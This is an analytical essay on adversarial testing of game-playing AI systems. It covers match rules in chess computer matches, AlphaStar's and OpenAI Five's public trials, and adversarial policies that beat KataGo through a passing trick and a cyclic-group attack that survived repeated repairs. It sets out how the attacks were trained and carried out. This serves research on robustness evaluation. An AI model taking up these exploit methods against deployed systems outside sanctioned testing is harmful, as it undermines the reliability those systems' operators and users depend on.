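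Six games are also a small sample. Suppose the champion and the computer are equally strong, with half their games drawn and each side winning a quarter. The computer would then score 3½ points or more in 39 percent of six-game matches. This calculation assumes that the games are independent and that the opponent does not change between them, which nobody outside IBM could confirm in 1997.

### Bahrain and the fear of memorised wins

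In 2002 Kramnik played Deep Fritz, a multiprocessor version of Fritz that ran on ordinary computers, so its makers could send him a copy. The organisers explained the match terms on their website in reply to ten hostile questions from Kasparov's chess site. Laight (2001) preserves the exchange in *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions*.

Accounts differ on how long Kramnik had the final version, in large part because the match was planned for 2001 but took place in October 2002. In September 2001, the organisers said that a copy had gone in early August to Miguel Illescas, the grandmaster helping Kramnik, and that the final version would follow that week. Illescas had also helped IBM prepare Deep Blue.

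There is good evidence that Kramnik's team had some version of Deep Fritz for more than a year before he played it, but not that the program was frozen for that long. If the programmers left the version delivered in 2001 unchanged during the postponement, he had the final version for about thirteen months. If they sent a newer one for 2002, he had the final version only from the date it arrived, and that date can't be determined from the 2001 answers.

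To detect changes to the program, the organisers planned to run it on a set of test positions. If its answers differed from those it had given before the match, its makers had to explain why to the arbiter and to Kramnik's team. This check is easy and sensible, but it can catch only changes that affect the program's answers on those positions. A programmer who improved the program's endgames would pass it if none of the test positions led to a similar endgame.

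The programmers could still adjust the opening book between games. They could add up to ten ply of new analysis each time, and they could change the weightings so that the program chose a different line already in the book. With seven gaps between the eight games, they could add at most 70 ply in total.

Kasparov's website described these terms as absurdly generous to Kramnik. It asked what would stop him and his assistants from finding hundreds of games that Fritz had lost, memorising them, and repeating eight in Bahrain. He could make up for a computer slower than the match machine by giving the program more time per move. The site also asked whether certain amateurs, rated around 2100 (hundreds of points below a world champion), could beat all the top programs under similar conditions.

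The organisers replied that the Fritz team could choose a different line of play in each game. A memorised win "might work once" but would not help in the other seven games, and preparing for every line the programmers might choose would take superhuman effort. They added that Kramnik could get the same kind of machine, and that different machines should find the same moves, only more slowly.

This reply relies on the right to update the program to make up for a freeze. If the program had been completely fixed, including its opening book, the objection would have been much harder to answer. A memorised win also works only if the opponent repeats its moves. If a program makes the same move in the same position 98 percent of the time, the chance that it repeats all of its first 40 moves is 0.98^40, or about 45 percent. At 95 percent per move, the chance is 13 percent. Preparing on slower hardware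 would also be tedious. If one processor does an eighth of the work of an eight-processor machine, it would need 16 hours to rehearse 40 moves that took the larger machine three minutes each.

Whether memorised wins spoil a match depends on what the match is supposed to show. Eight rehearsed games would mislead anyone trying to learn whether Fritz plays better chess than Kramnik. But a rehearsed win that succeeds in the match does show that a determined opponent with a copy of the program can beat it. That claim only requires that a way to win exists, so being able to reproduce the win strengthens the evidence.

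The match ended 4–4, with no sign of eight memorised games. According to ChessBase, which makes Fritz, Kramnik won games 2 and 3 by "picking the program apart" in simplified positions, where most of the powerful pieces were gone, and nearly did it again in game 4. That is a general weakness rather than a single losing game, so a different opening wouldn't necessarily hide it.

Kramnik led Fritz 3–1 at the halfway point, when there were two rest days. The Fritz team used them to study the weaknesses he had exposed and change the program's opening book so that the queens stayed on the board. Kramnik lost the next two games and drew the last two. The organisers had called the permitted changes to the book "an insignificant percentage", which was true by volume. But the book determines what kind of position the program has to play, so a small change to it could keep Fritz away from positions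 it handled badly without altering the engine, which calculates the moves.

Coaching wasn't the only possible cause of the swing, and the account of it comes from people with an interest in taking credit for it. Kramnik blundered in a difficult position in game 5, and in game 6 he resigned in a position he could have defended. Under the same coin-flip model as before, about 4 percent of eight-game matches between equal opponents would swing from at least 3–1 one way to at least 3–1 the other. Chance alone is therefore not a very good explanation, but fatigue or lost nerve might explain the swing as well as the new openings do.

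### A copy for the arbiter

Kasparov played again in January and February 2003, against an Israeli program called Deep Junior. He had previously asked IBM for logs of ten games, and the rules now entitled him to a working copy of the program. ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* (2003), which prints the final text of the rules, reports that the sides agreed on it only five days before the first game.

Kasparov's copy of Deep Junior had to be the version from the program's most recent official competition or the version from six months before the match, whichever was newer, so it could be up to six months out of date. ChessBase summarized this clause slightly differently, writing that the human gets the latest version six months before the event. The clause limits the version's age but doesn't give a delivery date, so we can't tell from it how long Kasparov had to study the program.

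Another clause made the copy less useful to Kasparov because it let the programmers make "any changes they wish to the machine" between games, including to the opening book and the endgame databases. A weakness he found at home might have been gone by the first game, and one he found in the first game might have been gone by the second. IBM had an equally broad right to change its program between games in 1997.

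During a game, however, the rules were much stricter. The operator couldn't alter the program's settings except to correct an accident, with the arbiter's permission. After a breakdown, the team had to restore the machine as accurately as possible to the state described in a document they had given the arbiter before the game. A technical official was to watch the repair and log everything they did. IBM's rule 13, by contrast, allowed a different machine to resume a game.

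The other big change was that, within 30 minutes of each game, the team had to give the arbiter a copy of the program it had used, so that officials could recreate any disputed position. The team also had to supply logs of each stage of the program's search, its evaluations and the time it took for each move. The arbiter kept the program confidential, and only he and a committee of experts could see the logs.

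This *reference copy* would have been ideal for settling the argument about game 2 in 1997. If Kasparov thought that a human had chosen a move, an official could set up the position, run the program and see whether it chose the same move, without IBM revealing its secrets to him. The timing would still let a dishonest team hand over a different program from the one that had just played, but that program would have to reproduce the moves and evaluations in the log, which would be hard to arrange in half an hour.

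Keeping a copy of each version does not stop the program from changing between games. The arbiter could have ended up with a different program for every game of the match, each tested only once. The copies would have let someone check later whether a change had repaired a weakness or created a new one, but only if the arbiter still had them and was willing to break confidentiality.

The Computer History Museum's *Defeating the World Chess Champion* counts two matches between a computer and a world champion after 1997 and records both as ties. Kasparov's 2003 match against Deep Junior ended 3–3, and Deep Junior's team chose which versions to use. The score is weak evidence about any one version, since a version used in only one game could contribute only one win, loss or draw.

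### Bonn and the near-freeze

The rules for Kramnik's 2006 match combined most of these ideas. He played a later version of Deep Fritz in Bonn from 25 November to 5 December. According to ChessPro's *Kramnik*, the rules required that he and the arbiter receive the final version by 1 October, 55 days before the first game. From then on, the programmers could fix bugs in the engine but could not add positional knowledge, meaning general understanding of which positions are good.

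If the programmers fixed anything, they had to notify Kramnik's team and the arbiter in writing, describe the specific change and demonstrate its effect on a test position. This is much better than a bare promise not to change the program, because it allows honest repairs and gives the tester a chance to react. But the rules gave "obvious positional errors" as an example of a bug, and correcting a positional error looks a lot like adding positional knowledge. A demonstration on one test position also shows only the effect the programmers intended, not what the fix does elsewhere.

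At any stage in the match, Kramnik's team could copy the exact engine from the tournament machine while the arbiter watched. He could then test the current version himself, although with games every second day he would have had roughly one free day to do so. The Fritz team also had to tell him and the organisers by 1 October what hardware it would use in the match, and the organisers had to do their best to find him a similar machine for training.

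The arbiter supervised the opening book more closely than in Bahrain. The Fritz team could again add up to ten ply per game and change the weightings, but now the arbiter typed in the changes himself from confidential instructions. After each game he tried to replay the opening on a computer with the program and book as originally delivered. The team had to explain any discrepancy and could lose the game for a violation. While the program was playing from its book, Kramnik could see the book on a screen beside him, including the weight of each possible move.

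In the 2003 Deep Junior match, the arbiter received each program after it had played, so he could check whether a program had really made the moves. In Bonn, the arbiter had the program eight weeks before the match, so he could also check whether Kramnik was facing the opponent he had prepared for. The rules required him to replay only the openings, but he could check more. The Fritz team had to tell him the size of the program's hash table (its working memory for positions it has already examined) so that he could reproduce its calculations.

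The team didn't have to tell Kramnik that size. According to the rules, it doesn't affect playing style but makes the choice of moves slightly unpredictable. This offered some protection against memorised wins, whether or not anyone intended it. Kramnik could study how the program played in general, but he couldn't be sure that a rehearsed game would unfold the same way. The arbiter had what he needed to investigate a complaint. The secrecy would have put Kramnik at a much greater disadvantage if it had covered a setting that changed the program's style.

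The rules also let the Fritz team replace a failed machine with an identical one or with a one- or two-processor machine, but not with a faster one. The arbiter had to approve the substitute and could test it.

FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) records that Deep Fritz won 4–2. Of the four results, this one supports the clearest claim about a particular program. The arbiter held a copy of Deep Fritz, and a nearly fixed version of the program outscored a champion who was entitled to eight weeks with it. The result also counts against the 2001 prediction that a champion with a copy of the program would win with prepared games. But a longer search might still have found a weakness in Deep Fritz, and under the same assumptions as before, a computer equal in strength to its opponent would score 4–2 or better in 19 percent of six-game matches.

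### Why the four scores can't settle which terms matter

The champions scored 42 percent of the points in 1997, 50 percent in 2002 and 2003, and 33 percent in 2006. The programs were improving over this period, which could easily hide any benefit from giving the champions a frozen copy of the program, so these scores don't show that the copy made them play worse.

In 1997, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches, on hardware that nobody else had. Later programs ran on ordinary processors and made up for the weaker hardware with better software. By the time of his oral history, Campbell suspected that the top commercial programs were as good as Deep Blue had been. Kramnik and Kasparov had different playing styles, and by 2003 Kasparov had six more years of experience with computers than when he lost to Deep Blue.

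The two halves of Kramnik's Bahrain match against Deep Fritz make a closer comparison than his Bahrain and Bonn matches do. Those two matches had the same player, program name and ten-ply limit, but the program used in Bonn in 2006 was four years newer, and the Bonn rules changed several things at once. Within the Bahrain match, the obvious difference between the halves was the coaching of the openings, although Kramnik was also more tired in the second half, after four games.

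To measure how much a copy of the program helps, one player would have to face the same version on the same machine, sometimes after a month with a copy and sometimes without one. If half the games were draws, detecting a difference of ten percentage points in his score at two standard errors would take about a hundred games under each condition. He would also have to forget what he had learned from the copy before playing the games without it, or play all of those games first, in which case improvement from practice could be mistaken for an effect of the copy.

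## AlphaStar and OpenAI Five in matches against people

The chess programmers could adjust a program between games, but the champion still faced recognisably the same opponent each time. The first professionals to play AlphaStar, the AI company DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, faced a different player in every game. The game's two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings in real time. They see only the parts of the map near their own units and have to scout for the rest.

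DeepMind trained AlphaStar as a "league" of hundreds of agents, versions of the program that played one another and developed different strategies. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company worked out which mixture of agents was hardest to exploit and drew a different agent from it for each game.

AlphaStar agents won their first two series 5–0, against Dario "TLO" Wünsch on 12 December 2018 and, after up to another week of training, against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz on 19 December (Korzekwa, 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*). TLO was at a disadvantage because the agents had learned only Protoss, one of the game's three races, and he normally plays another, whereas MaNa specialises in Protoss.

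A 5–0 score is weaker evidence than it looks, because even against a single fixed agent, a player with a 45 percent chance of winning each game would lose five in a row about 5 percent of the time. MaNa also played five different agents once each, so he could exploit a weakness he noticed in one only if a later agent shared it.

The December matches show that the mixture could beat a strong professional who had no second try at any of its agents. DeepMind could reasonably argue that the mixture was the system and that changing agents was part of how it played, so the matches tested the real system. But DeepMind drew the agents without replacement, while someone who could keep playing the mixture would eventually meet the same ones again.

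### MaNa's win in January

DeepMind kept the results secret until it announced them in a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. MaNa played one more game that day and won with harassment tactics that exposed what Korzekwa calls a blatant failure by AlphaStar to manage its units sensibly.

MaNa's opponent was an eleventh agent. The December agents could see everything visible to their units anywhere on the map at once, while this one had to move a camera around, as people do. It had also trained for only seven days, about half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. He had now played five games and had five weeks to think about them.

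Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training mattered most. The new agent seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less likely to split its army, which would make sense if it couldn't watch both places at once. The agents that played TLO had trained for about as long as this one, and they lost 94 percent of their league games against the agents that later played MaNa.

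DeepMind's internal ratings fit neither explanation very well. The camera version was rated almost level with a version that saw the whole map, and at least as high as the agents that had beaten MaNa. If the agent in the live game was that strong, neither the camera nor the missing week should have made much difference. But these ratings came from games between agents, so they could easily miss a weakness that only a person would think of attacking.

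The remaining possible explanation is MaNa's experience. Agents learn to handle the tactics that other agents try, and perhaps no other agent had tried MaNa's. If so, the December agents may have had the same flaw, which he needed a few games to find. Korzekwa finds this explanation hard to dismiss, partly because later versions made similar mistakes.

One game can't separate the three causes, but a few more games could have helped. If MaNa had beaten one of the December agents with the same tactics, that would have shown that the flaw predated the camera. If a professional of similar strength who had never played AlphaStar had beaten the camera agent just as easily, MaNa's experience would look less important. DeepMind's league kept frozen copies of its agents, so the old opponents presumably still existed, but only DeepMind could run them again.

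### Anonymous games on the public servers

That summer DeepMind entered new versions of AlphaStar in Europe's ordinary online rankings. They all used a camera view, and DeepMind limited how fast they could act. Players could opt in to possibly facing AlphaStar, but DeepMind did not tell them which opponent it was.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports results for three AlphaStar checkpoints. With each race, the earliest played 30 games, the middle one 60 and the final one 30. The final checkpoint won 25 of its 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 with each of the other races, or 61 of 90 in total. Its ratings placed it above 99.8 percent of ranked players.

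This design is good for measuring average strength. Each checkpoint was fixed, the ranking system chose the opponents, and nobody could prepare specially for AlphaStar. But an opponent who doesn't know he is playing a program has no reason to try odd tactics that might confuse it, and he can't ask for a rematch if he finds a weakness. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

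Some players identified AlphaStar even though the trial was blind. After 50 games, they noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Replays showed the accounts doing things that would be extremely difficult for a human. DeepMind began switching accounts regularly to keep the trial blind.

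Players were also collecting AlphaStar's mistakes. In replays they shared, Korzekwa saw suspected AlphaStar accounts trap themselves inside their own bases, crowd their units into dangerous bottlenecks and stick with tactics that weren't working. A public list of such habits would help testers in an adversarial evaluation. By changing accounts, DeepMind protected its estimate of AlphaStar's average strength but made the list much harder to use.

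DeepMind looked for exploits during training. Some league agents, called main exploiters, trained only against the current main agents to find their flaws, and could play them far more times than any human could. The main agents also trained against frozen copies of the exploiters. This arrangement amounts to a red team working alongside a developer with a full update right. Vinyals and colleagues found that the exploiters did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit, at least by opponents of that kind.

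People may still find weaknesses the exploiters missed. Dave Churchill, a researcher on StarCraft programs, told Scientific American that AlphaStar remained vulnerable to strategies it hadn't encountered. In DeepMind's second post, *AlphaStar* (October 2019), MaNa praises the new version but says he can still spot some of its weaknesses. The anonymous games couldn't test whether he could have turned them into a reliable way to win.

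### The one-against-one Dota bot

In 2017, OpenAI ran a test closer to an open attack, with a bot that played a one-against-one version of Dota 2. The full game has two teams of five, and each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how the company brought the bot to The International, the game's annual championship, and kept changing it during the week.

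| August 2017 | Changes since the previous games | Results, bot first |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 | – | Blitz 3–0, Pajkatt 2–1, CC&C 3–0 |
| Wednesday 9 | Training with the items Pajkatt used to win; Monday's bot for the opening phase | Arteezy 10–0 |
| Thursday 10 | A new model for blocking the computer-controlled soldiers at the start; more training | Sumail 6–0 |
| Friday 11 | A version that beat Thursday's in 60 percent of games | Dendi 2–0 |

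Pajkatt beat the bot by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. OpenAI added that purchase to the bot's training, so the next professional faced a bot that had practised against it. On Wednesday the newest version was losing a lot of health in the opening, so the team combined it with Monday's bot, which played the opening, and finished twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived.

The results in the table add up to 26–1, but that total combines games played by at least four different bots. Sumail's games show how much the version, or a little practice, could matter. After losing 6–0 to Thursday's bot, he called it unbeatable, then won two out of three games against Wednesday's bot, which had just beaten Arteezy 10–0. Sumail may have been better suited to Wednesday's bot, or he may have learned something from his six losses. Either way, the bot's ten straight wins over one top player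 were a poor guide to its next three games against another.

OpenAI also set up the bot at an event where players tried to beat it "by any means possible" over more than 1,000 games. The successful exploits were of three kinds:

- *Leading the soldiers away.* A player repeatedly lured the bot's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing him around the map. Eventually the bot's tower fell.
- *Buying speed.* Two cheap items made the player's hero much faster than the bot's at the start, which allowed a quick first kill. The player then had to use that lead to kill the bot once more.
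- *Landing early spells.* Several very skilled players killed the bot at the start by hitting it with three to five spells in a short time.

The professionals had mostly tested how well the bot played Dota. The public event tested whether people could find any way to beat it, and they did. The spells took a lot of skill, but the soldier trick worked by putting the bot in a situation it had apparently never learned to handle. OpenAI's list is evidence that these exploits existed, but it doesn't include how often each one worked.

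OpenAI thought it could fix these exploits much as it had fixed Pajkatt's. That's plausible for the three known tricks, but players found them after Pajkatt's had been fixed. Only another open event with the repaired bot could have shown whether players would run out of new ways to win.

### Four days against the internet

OpenAI asked the same question about OpenAI Five, its program for the five-against-five game Dota 2. On 13 April 2019, Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. At the event, OpenAI announced the OpenAI Five Arena, which let anyone play Five online for 78 hours, from the evening of 18 April to the end of 21 April. In a post on 15 April, OpenAI (2019) described the Arena as a test of how far Five was exploitable "or can otherwise be reliably beaten".

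Unlike the 2017 bot, Five did not change during the Arena. On Reddit at the time, team member nadipity relayed a colleague's explanation that OpenAI had exported a frozen model a few days earlier and that Five was not learning from the games. The colleague added that they "probably" wouldn't switch to a newer model, which left a switch possible. But WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* also reports that everyone played the same version, and that teams responded by repeating whatever had worked.

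*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports a final count of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. OpenAI Five lost 42 of them, to 29 teams, a loss rate of 0.58 percent. The first loss came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. One team later won ten games in a row.

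If the test had stopped just before that first loss, with no losses in 459 games, the 3/n rule would have put the 95 percent upper bound on the loss rate at 3/459, or 0.65 percent. The loss rate for the whole event was just below that bound, so the rule worked as a prediction of how often an average team would win.

The average win rate of 0.58 percent would have been a very poor guide to the team that won ten games in a row. At that rate, a team's chance of winning ten particular games in a row is about 4 in 10^23. A team that won half its games would do it about once in a thousand tries, and one that won 80 percent would do it 11 percent of the time. Because this streak was picked as the best among thousands of teams, ten wins don't pin down the team's true win rate, but it was almost certainly far above the average.

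And because Five was frozen, whatever let that team win was already there during the 459 games in which nobody won.

An average win rate of 0.58 percent could mean that every team has a 0.58 percent chance in each game. It could also mean that 99 percent of games are played by teams with no chance, and the other 1 percent by teams that win 58 percent of the time. A developer who cares about the ordinary player can treat these cases alike, but one who worries about a determined attacker can't, because in the second case the attacker only has to be, or learn from, one of the good teams.

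The Arena looks more like the second case. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24 percent of their games, about 40 times the overall rate. That figure overstates their skill, since it leaves out equally good teams that happened to lose every game. If the figure pools all their games, those 29 teams played about 175 games in total, and people won none of the other 7,000 or so. One team accounted for nearly a quarter of Five's losses.

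### Abandoned games and missing heroes

The 99.4 percent also depends on how OpenAI counted abandoned games. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games that Five won, some right after choosing heroes. Berner and colleagues count these as wins for Five because people often quit when they are losing. This is a fair way to score a match, but a team that leaves before the fighting starts has hardly tested Five. Without the abandoned games, Five lost 42 of 4,117, or 1.0 percent. If teams abandoned the same share of the first 459 games, only about 260 were completed, and the upper bound rises to 1.2 percent.

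The restrictions on the game matter more. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed several items that let a player control extra units. A commenter in nadipity's Reddit session calculated that 17 heroes allow 6,188 different teams of five, against more than 167 million for all 117. The Arena therefore covered about 0.004 percent of possible line-ups.

The heroes available in OpenAI Five's matches weren't necessarily a representative sample. Five tended to group its heroes and push forward early, which players usually counter by going around the group to attack undefended buildings. A commenter in a thread started by gwern pointed out that the heroes best suited to this counter weren't in the pool. Player.One adds that teams couldn't ban heroes before a game, as they normally can.

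A match the previous August had already given evidence that the choice of heroes could decide a game. OpenAI (2018) let the audience pick Five's heroes for the third game, and the audience deliberately chose a bad set. Five's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9 percent before play began, and it lost. In the Arena, opponents couldn't force Five into a line-up like that.

### OpenAI's conclusion

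Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, concluded that "no one was able to find the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits" that beat hand-programmed bots. For the restricted game, the average team's results are fairly good evidence for this claim about easy exploits. Players were sharing ideas on Reddit and Discord, as ONE Esports reports, and Five couldn't change in response. If someone had found a trick as simple as leading the soldiers away, other teams would probably have copied it and Five would have lost hundreds of games.

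OpenAI had also set out to answer a harder question, whether anyone could reliably beat Five. Ten straight wins suggest that one team could, at least for a while. The team may have played excellent Dota or found a weakness that took skill to exploit, and the score alone doesn't show which. Brockman also took the Arena as a reason for confidence that future AI systems would be "robust and hard to subvert", but four days of a restricted game are far too little evidence for that.

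Players also got less practice in the 78-hour window than the size of the crowd suggests. The average team played 2.3 competitive games, and GamesBeat reports that the average player played for two and a half hours, apparently including games with Five as a teammate. One person played for nearly 30 hours. Professional teams had little reason to take part seriously, because the Arena offered no prize comparable to a tournament's and preparing for a 17-hero version of Dota wouldn't help them elsewhere. MaNa beat AlphaStar in their sixth game, while most Arena teams played Five fewer than six times.

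### What a longer trial could have shown

The most useful way to spend another month would have been to invite the ten-win team back. A hundred more games against the same frozen version would have measured a win rate of around 75 percent to within about nine percentage points either way. If the team had then written down its method and given it to ordinary players, those players' results would have shown whether the wins depended on a trick others could use or on the team's own skill.

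A longer trial could also have tracked how Five's loss rate changed as players learned. The Arena results are only weak evidence about this. By WIN.gg's count, three teams had beaten Five after the first 1,000 games, and 26 more did so in the next 6,257. The rise from 3 to about 4 new winning teams per 1,000 games could easily be chance. By the fourth week of a longer trial, only a few very good players might have remained, so researchers would have needed to break down the average loss rate by how long each team had practised.

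Keeping Five frozen for a month would have been awkward because Valve, which makes Dota, regularly changes the game's rules and heroes. Five needed more training to keep up with each new version. During the Arena, nadipity wrote that the team hoped no update would arrive before the event ended. OpenAI could have kept an old version of the game running for the trial, but players would have had to downgrade their own copies to join.

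The team gave this upkeep as the main reason for closing public access. Running Five was a smaller burden, since one game needed only about 16 processor cores. OpenAI retired Five as a competitor and had no plans to keep it open to the public, so the players who had spent the weekend learning to beat it could no longer play against it.

By May 2019, only OpenAI could still play against Five. That May and June, it trained a new agent, Rerun, which reached a win rate of over 98 percent against Five's final version. Rerun learned by playing itself, so its wins don't reveal a particular exploit, but they do show that Five could be beaten far more often than in the 0.58 percent of games that human teams won.

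## KataGo, its repairs and the renewed attacks

David Wu published KataGo, a free program for the board game Go, in 2019. Unlike OpenAI Five, the exact version of KataGo that researchers attacked in 2022 is still available for anyone to download. KataGo's developers release checkpoints from its whole training history, so attackers can keep one version fixed and train against it for as long as they can pay for the computing. Meanwhile, the developers are free to repair KataGo, and the attackers can then target the repaired version.

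In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and the program searches through possible continuations before it plays. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move. Without search, the strongest network of mid-2022 played like a weak professional. Above about 128 visits, it was better than any human, so a win rate against KataGo is hard to interpret without the number of visits.

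### Training against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their method had four parts:

1. The adversary starts as a small network with random weights, so it knows nothing about Go.
2. It plays game after game against the frozen copy and learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.
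3. When it searches ahead, it asks the copy's network how KataGo would reply, instead of assuming that KataGo plays as it does.
4. It begins against an early, weak checkpoint. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later checkpoint, and eventually to the strongest network with more and more search.

The third part requires gray-box access to the copy. KataGo's weights are public, so Wang and colleagues could have used them too, but chose not to.

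The method also assumes that the copy stays fixed. Over many thousands of games, the adversary learns how one network responds, and some of what it learns doesn't work against another. One adversary specialised so heavily in the strongest network that its win rate against an earlier, weaker one fell to around 22 percent, with neither network using search.

Wang and colleagues had a novice on their team play their two main adversaries, and the novice beat both. This ruled out the possibility that the adversaries beat KataGo simply by playing better Go, which wouldn't have revealed any particular weakness.

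### A repair that worked against one attack

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary claimed one corner and left scattered stones elsewhere on the board. KataGo's network estimated that it was far ahead, so KataGo passed. The adversary passed too, and under the scoring rules KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. Human players would normally have agreed to remove those stones, but KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. The trick worked only at weak settings and failed once KataGo used 32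 visits or more.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo's code that forbids it to pass until passing can't change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. By the 3/n rule, the adversary's win rate was at most about 0.3 percent. A developer who tested the repair only by replaying the old attack would have judged it a success.

The repair introduced a new weakness. In a *seki*, a standoff where whoever moves first loses stones, both players should pass, but the repair often prevented KataGo from passing. Another adversary learned to set up such standoffs. It consistently beat the repaired version but lost to the unrepaired one.

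When Wang and colleagues repeated their main training run against the repaired copy, the new adversary exposed a much bigger weakness that had been there all along. It learned to build a small group of stones and lure KataGo into surrounding it with a ring, then slowly encircle the ring and capture it. Someone who has played Go for a few months might see the danger in time, but KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

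This *cyclic* attack won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search, and 95.7 percent of 1,052 games when it used 4,096 visits, a setting at which it plays far above human strength. The attack won 97.3 percent of games against the unrepaired version at the same number of visits, so the repair hadn't caused the problem. More search made the unrepaired KataGo lose less often, but it still lost 72 percent of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

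### How long the search took

Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 percent of the computing that Wang and colleagues estimated for KataGo itself. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that after 164 GPU-days the adversary could beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. At about that stage, it still won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Its win rate at that setting reached 65 percent after 750 GPU-days and 94 percent after 1,206. The remaining thousand GPU-days added less than two percentage points, though they included training against much deeper search.

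Suppose a team has a hundred such processors and the work divides perfectly between them. If they stop after a day and a half, they have a clean result at 4,096 visits and might well conclude that search protects KataGo. If they continue for twelve days, they find that KataGo almost always loses. The simple tester-weeks model assumes a constant rate of discovery, so it would greatly overstate how much the short test showed. The twelve days also exclude the time needed to invent the method.

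### What three years of public use missed

By the time of the attack, Go enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it for three years. They had fixed copies, public weights and no deadline, which is better access than almost any tester of a commercial AI system has. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either the passing trick or the cyclic weakness before. They add that people may have already noticed Go programs misjudging ring-shaped groups, but that nobody knew an opponent could produce such groups at will.

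KataGo had also played about 57 million training games against itself. The cyclic adversary needed about a million, less than 2 percent as many.

Ordinary play rarely leads to these positions. In *Go has been un-solved*, a forum discussion, KataGo's developer estimates that a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play. The attack also starts with bad moves, and someone who wants to win or improve has no reason to play that way for a hundred moves. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10.

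In terms of the earlier model, the public provided an enormous number of tester-weeks, but the rate of discovery r for this weakness was close to zero. Three years without a discovery was good evidence about weaknesses that people would run into in normal play, but very poor evidence about what an attacker would find by deliberately trying strange things.

Once the adversary had found the attack, people could copy it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot available on a public server. The bot belonged to someone else, and he could see only its moves. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, includes his win over a newer KataGo network at 100,000 visits.

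Finding the weakness took a frozen copy of KataGo and about a million games, but neither was needed to exploit it afterwards. If its developers had withdrawn the old network the day after the discovery, Pelrine could still have beaten the network's successors.

Keeping a system private might not have helped much either. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. Both rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. People using the cyclic attack have also beaten FineArt, a program whose code is not public.

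### Replaying the old attack and searching for a new one

Wu responded in mid-December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He chose many of these positions by hand from the adversary's games. This taught KataGo to handle the attack with little effect on its normal play. The old adversary won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network playing at only 32 visits.

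Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the retrained networks. It won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

Tseng and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, repeated this cycle with later networks. They trained two adversaries that beat the December 2023 network, one in 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and the other in 91 percent at 512. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both to KataGo's training. The adversaries' win rates against the May 2024 network dropped to 3 percent and 0 percent at the same settings. A new adversary then beat that network in 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

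The table compares the two ways of checking each repair. In the last row's experiment, Tseng and colleagues made the repairs themselves. The compute figures include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The percentages are shares of KataGo's own training compute. They use Tseng and colleagues' higher estimate of that compute, which lowers the figure for the first cyclic adversary from 14 percent to 10.

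| Repair | Old attack's win rate | Fresh attack's win rate | Fresh attack's cost in GPU-days (share of KataGo's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0% without search | 95.7% at 4,096 visits | 2,223 (10%) |
| Training on cyclic positions, to May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits | 3,378 (13%) |
| Added positions from two newer attacks, to May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits, 0% at 512 | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 (9%) |
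| Nine rounds of attack and repair | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 7,337 (26%) |

All four repairs would have passed a test that only replayed the old attack. That test is still worth running, since a repair that fails it is no good. But a developer who trains a system on an attack should expect the system to beat that attack whether or not it has learned anything more general, and the fresh attacks show that these systems mostly had not.

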